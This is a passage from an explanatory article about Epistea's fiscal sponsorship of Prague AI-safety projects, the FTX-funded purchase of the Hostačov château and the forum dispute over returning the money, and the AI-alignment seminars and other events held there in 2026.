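It is not entirely clear who organises the school now. Anna Gajdova published the 2026 call on LessWrong on 20 May with Tomáš Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovařík and Kulveit. Kotíková is not among them. In 2023 Epistea listed HAAISS among the projects it supported, not among its own. Since Epistea also received the 2025 grant, researchers most likely plan the teaching and invite the speakers, while Epistea manages the money and perhaps some of the logistics. This arrangement may have changed by 2026.

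The call appeared less than eight weeks before the school began, which is enough time for a student in Vienna but may be tight for someone who needs a visa.

### How much do the projects rely on Epistea?

The grants show that Epistea had a practical role. Several projects that needed a charity to receive their money named Epistea, and an experienced funder accepted it in successive grant rounds. A nearby sponsor has clear advantages for a group in Prague because it knows Czech employment law and can help foreign researchers with the immigration office.

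But most of the projects could probably have found another sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list names Ashgro as the recipient or joint recipient for eight entries, compared with three for Epistea. Ashgro's clients included AI Safety Camp, which had taken part in the first Prague Fall Season, so a group could use Epistea's rooms without having Epistea as its sponsor. Clients can also outgrow Ashgro, as did Timaeus, an alignment research group that received its 2024 recommendation through Ashgro and its 2025 recommendation through its own company. If Epistea had not existed, the AI Futures Project would most likely have lost a few weeks finding another sponsor. ACS and HAAISS would have had a harder time, because they need somebody to deal with Czech paperwork.

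The grant amounts are little evidence of how well Epistea did the work. The fund's evaluators estimated the value of giving more money to ACS or PIBBSS, and the sponsor's competence was at most a small part of that judgement. Only the $229,000 for Epistea's general support, about 7 per cent of the total, reflects a funder's view of the organisation itself. PIBBSS named Epistea again in the second half of 2023 after using it in the first, which suggests it was at least content with the service. But changing sponsors in the middle of a year is troublesome, so a mildly dissatisfied client might also have stayed.

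## What happened with the château bought with FTX money?

Kotíková led the château project separately from Epistea. In July 2022, while she was relaunching Epistea and preparing the first Prague Fall Season, the FTX Foundation granted about $4.5 million (107 million crowns) for an international events centre she had proposed. About $3.5 million of this was reportedly spent on Hostačov, a château in the Czech Highlands about 70 minutes from Prague. FTX went bankrupt that November. By December, members of the Effective Altruism Forum were arguing about whether the money should be returned.

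### Who received the money, and who owned the château?

The grant went to the Czech association that runs the ESPR summer programme. Kulveit, who chaired the association, explained on the forum that ESPR could receive tax-exempt money from a US foundation because it already had an equivalency determination, a formal finding that a foreign organisation is comparable to an American public charity. ESPR therefore acted as the project's fiscal sponsor, much as Epistea does for its clients. He also said that he was a friend of Kotíková's, that he had not made the funding decision, and that ESPR had no part in running the property.

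Forbes reported in early 2023, in an article quoted at length by Balloon Juice, an American blog hostile to the purchase, that the money had paid for a company that owned the château. Buying a company would help to explain why descriptions of the ownership differed. A Czech article said that Kotíková, or ESPR, had bought the château. Kotíková replied that she did not own it personally but was chief executive of the organisation that did, which was neither ESPR nor the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Her account fits the Forbes report, because the company would still have owned the château after being sold. But it leaves open who held the company's shares and could therefore decide to sell the château.

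The accounts also differ on when the purchase was completed. Kulveit wrote that the parties signed the grant agreement in July and that the purchase was complete and visible in the property registry by mid-October, after checks by lawyers, accountants and technicians. Kotíková, writing after FTX had collapsed, said the transaction had been "finalized this week". She may have meant a later step, such as the handover.

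### Why buy a château?

Kotíková had organised events for more than ten years. She said she wanted a permanent venue because she had seen places influence the outcomes of events, and had seen good events fail to happen because no suitable venue was ready. She wanted somewhere inspiring and practical where people could think and make things together. She called the project experimental and its theory of change (the reasoning that links an activity to its intended results) "well thought out" but uncertain. She said that if it did not produce enough value, the property could be sold and the money spent on other projects.

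She also said that it was not an effective altruism project and covered a broader range of work. Kulveit gave the example of a possible workshop on epistemics for decision-makers, where someone who worked on AI regulation could learn to think in probabilities and judge conflicting statements from different parties. Most of the guests would come from outside effective altruism.

According to Kulveit, Kotíková had spent years looking for a venue and had investigated dozens of alternatives. Some were much cheaper but needed years of expensive building work. Hostačov was already a hotel that held weddings and corporate meetings, and it could take about 60 people. Kulveit thought it was well placed for European events of at least three or four days, since people could reach it from almost any large European airport in under five hours. He thought the trip made sense for guests from other continents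 if they came for a week or more.

He also wrote that Hostačov was much cheaper than the comparable venues in Oxford and near Berkeley. The Oxford venue was Wytham Abbey, a manor house that the charity Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 for £14.9 million, or about $18.6 million, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Hostačov cost less than a fifth of that. Being cheaper than Wytham Abbey doesn't prove that Hostačov was good value, though, and many forum members thought buying Wytham Abbey was a mistake.

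Kulveit estimated that a venue can easily contribute around 20 per cent to an event's success, on what he called an intuitive "goodness" metric. He offered no data for this guess, but it gives a rough idea of how busy the château would have to be to justify its cost. If the $3.5 million could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, owning Hostačov costs $175,000 a year before repairs and staff. A 20 per cent improvement covers that only if the château hosts events that would be worth $875,000 a year in an ordinary venue. Income from weddings and other paying guests would reduce that figure.

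The calculation leaves out Kotíková's second reason, which may be the better one. If an event would not happen without the venue, the venue accounts for much more than a fifth of the event's value. But Hostačov was already available to rent, so the case for buying it depends on what an owner can do that a renter can't, such as keeping dates free for a month-long programme, charging less to groups with little money or furnishing the rooms for research. Neither Kotíková nor Kulveit compared buying with renting in their forum comments, although Kotíková offered to say more once she had announced the project.

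### Should the money go back?

The forum dispute grew out of a rumour. One user had heard people talk for months about "EA Prague" buying a castle. Another checked the Czech groups' addresses and grants and at first found no sign of a castle. This user then found an article relaying a report by iROZHLAS and quoted it in translation in the post *ESPR should return the FTX-funded chateau*.

In the post, the critic demanded that Kotíková and ESPR return the money, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, appeared to have admitted in an interview that the exchange mixed funds in breach of its own terms of service. "I don't think we should profit off this," the critic wrote. The critic also demanded that organisations disclose purchases of this size on their websites or the forum, especially after the controversy over Wytham Abbey.

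Kotíková answered that ESPR could not return the property or the money at that point. She knew of no legal way to send money "back to FTX" so that it would reliably reach the customers who had lost it. She expected the bankruptcy to take years and said she had a responsibility in the meantime to the staff, the property and the project. According to the article quoted in *ESPR should return the FTX-funded chateau*, she was ready to return the money if called upon.

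Kulveit argued that a Czech non-profit that accepts a donation for a specific purpose cannot simply pass it to a private company in the Bahamas, and that doing so would probably be illegal, though he added that this was not legal advice. He thought the reasonable course was to follow the contracts and wait for the courts.

This is a good argument against transferring the money immediately, but it leaves open whether the grantees should eventually give it up, since someone who wanted to repay it could also have waited for the courts. The grantees could also continue with the project and still repay much of the money later, because a château keeps much of its value while people hold workshops in it, whereas a grant spent on salaries is gone. Kotíková's point that the property could be sold therefore supports both keeping the money and repaying it, since the proceeds could go to other projects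 or to FTX's creditors.

Kulveit also argued that the grantees had acted in good faith. They could check that the foundation was a legitimate organisation, but nobody could expect them to uncover a fraud inside FTX. He pointed out that anyone with reliable evidence that the exchange was insolvent would have held information probably worth more than all the foundation's donations. He objected to the suggestion that Bankman-Fried had thought up the project, because Kotíková had worked on it for years.

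The critic replied that the post had made none of these accusations. It had not alleged anything illegal, claimed that the project was Bankman-Fried's idea, called a grant suspicious merely because it came from FTX, or described the château as a place for leisure. Kulveit had earlier called several of the post's claims "misleading, incomplete or false", and the critic complained that he never identified them in his long reply.

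The critic was mostly right about this. The post asked for the money back because of what had emerged after the grant, so the grantees' good faith in July was irrelevant. They could have accepted the money innocently and still had a reason to return it once they learned where it came from. The correction about ownership was more relevant, because the article quoted in the post said that Kotíková or ESPR had bought the château.

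Kulveit expected the Czech press and opponents of vaccines and lockdowns to read the thread. He wrote that these opponents, who disliked him and Kotíková for their Covid work, had noticed the purchase and were trying to connect it with conspiracy theories. This explains why he rebutted accusations that the critic had never made, but it also made his answer to a fairly narrow question about repayment less direct.

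Another forum member thought the critic had given hardly any reason for returning the money and had ignored weeks of discussion about what FTX grantees should do. The critic answered that the discussion took place when the collapse could still have been a misunderstanding, before Bankman-Fried's interview.

Kotíková said she had always planned to announce the purchase, and that her team was making changes to the building before inviting applications for events. Kulveit added that it would have been odd to announce the purchase before it was complete. The critic accepted that they might not want to discuss an unfinished purchase, but thought they could have disclosed it in October, November or December.

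The critic had the better case on this point. A buyer has good reasons to keep quiet while a purchase may still fall through, but by Kulveit's dates those reasons ended in mid-October. FTX's collapse a few weeks later made the source of the money a matter of public interest, whether or not the rooms were ready. A short notice in November would have spared the critic the search and let Kotíková explain the project before the press did.

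### The bankruptcy

It was unclear whether the grant fell within FTX's bankruptcy. Kotíková told Forbes that FTX Philanthropy Inc., later renamed the FTX Foundation, had issued the grant agreement. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site that summarised the Forbes report, notes that this entity was not among the debtors in the case. Kotíková said that nobody had yet established the exact source of the money or whether it was "subject to bankruptcy proceedings". The answer could matter because a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover money that the company gave away before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong.

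Routes for repayment appeared later. ForkLog reports that Effective Ventures returned $26.8 million in a settlement with the FTX estate. In September 2025 the FTX Recovery Trust, which oversees the bankruptcy process, announced a third major payout to creditors, of $1.6 billion, according to Multizone's *Bankrupt Exchange FTX Set to Repay $1.6B to Creditors* (2025). Kotíková said in 2022 that she knew of no reliable route. That may well have been correct then, but it would be a weaker reason for keeping the money today.

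It is unclear whether the FTX estate ever asked for the Hostačov grant back or reached an agreement over it. Effective Ventures settled with the estate, but that is not evidence that ESPR did, nor does the château's continued use show that the estate gave up a claim.

### Hostačov in 2026

The château still hosts events. The venue's page, Hostačov Château, lists 17 bedrooms, up to 60 beds, six meeting spaces, a library and a pool, and groups rent the whole building. The page does not name an owner. Hostačov's summer programme describes 2026 as the first full summer of the château's "next chapter", which suggests a recent change in how it is run. Kotíková's current role, if any, is unclear.

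The best-documented event there is the first AFFINE seminar on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. It was due to run from 28 April to 28 May. In AFFINE's call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the organisers offered free places, with food and accommodation, to up to 30 people. They particularly wanted promising newcomers. They thought most AI safety work avoided the central problem, and asked participants to spend the month understanding it instead of producing new research.

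Participants learned mainly by teaching one another. Each picked a topic, read about it and discussed it until they could explain it to someone else. They used an app to advertise the topics they could teach, and visiting researchers gave talks and individual advice. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, had doubted the plan, warning that people study existing papers and mathematics to escape the harder job of working on a problem with no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that the seminar would start with understanding the problem thoroughly and that research skills would take longer. Mayer later joined as a mentor.

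Thirty people took part, and a month later the organisers published a retrospective. On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, and were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. The organisers collected these self-reported ratings, which cannot show whether anyone will do better research. The organisers admitted that they had "messed up a bunch". They had scheduled too much, and participants had kept trying to guess what output the organisers secretly wanted. They plan to leave more time for thinking at a whiteboard, and have scheduled AFFINE's second seminar for January.

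The seminar is also a small test of the argument for the château. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) reports a budget of $179,520, covered by a private funder, or about $6,000 a participant including staff and preparation. One commenter noted that the venue and food would be the largest cost and asked whether the team could try the idea somewhere cheaper. The seminar did need a place where about 30 people could live and work for a month, and this is the kind of event Kotíková wanted to make possible. But a participant who had also spent a month at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue, praised AFFINE for its concentration of people with interesting ideas about alignment, so the company may have mattered more than the building.

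AFFINE's organisers thank the Hostačov staff and list Kulveit as a mentor. They do not mention Kotíková or Epistea.

Three other AI-related gatherings are known only from plans published beforehand. The first was a residency in July for people working on AI safety, existential risk, governance and the philosophy of technology. Hostačov's organisers arranged it around the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague so people could move between the two. The second, Wayfinding, was a weekend for about 60 people from 31 July to 2 August, organised with EA Czechia. Its subjects were what is happening in AI, what this requires of people and which institutions they should build. The third was a three-day gathering in late August on ecology and culture as well as technology. Hostačov's organisers expected 50 to 120 people but were still settling the details and looking for contributors.

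The rest of the summer calendar had little to do with AI. It included a private wedding, a company retreat and a Czech youth camp on civic engagement. In June, Hostačov's organisers invited volunteers to spend four days building outdoor showers and clearing the grounds.
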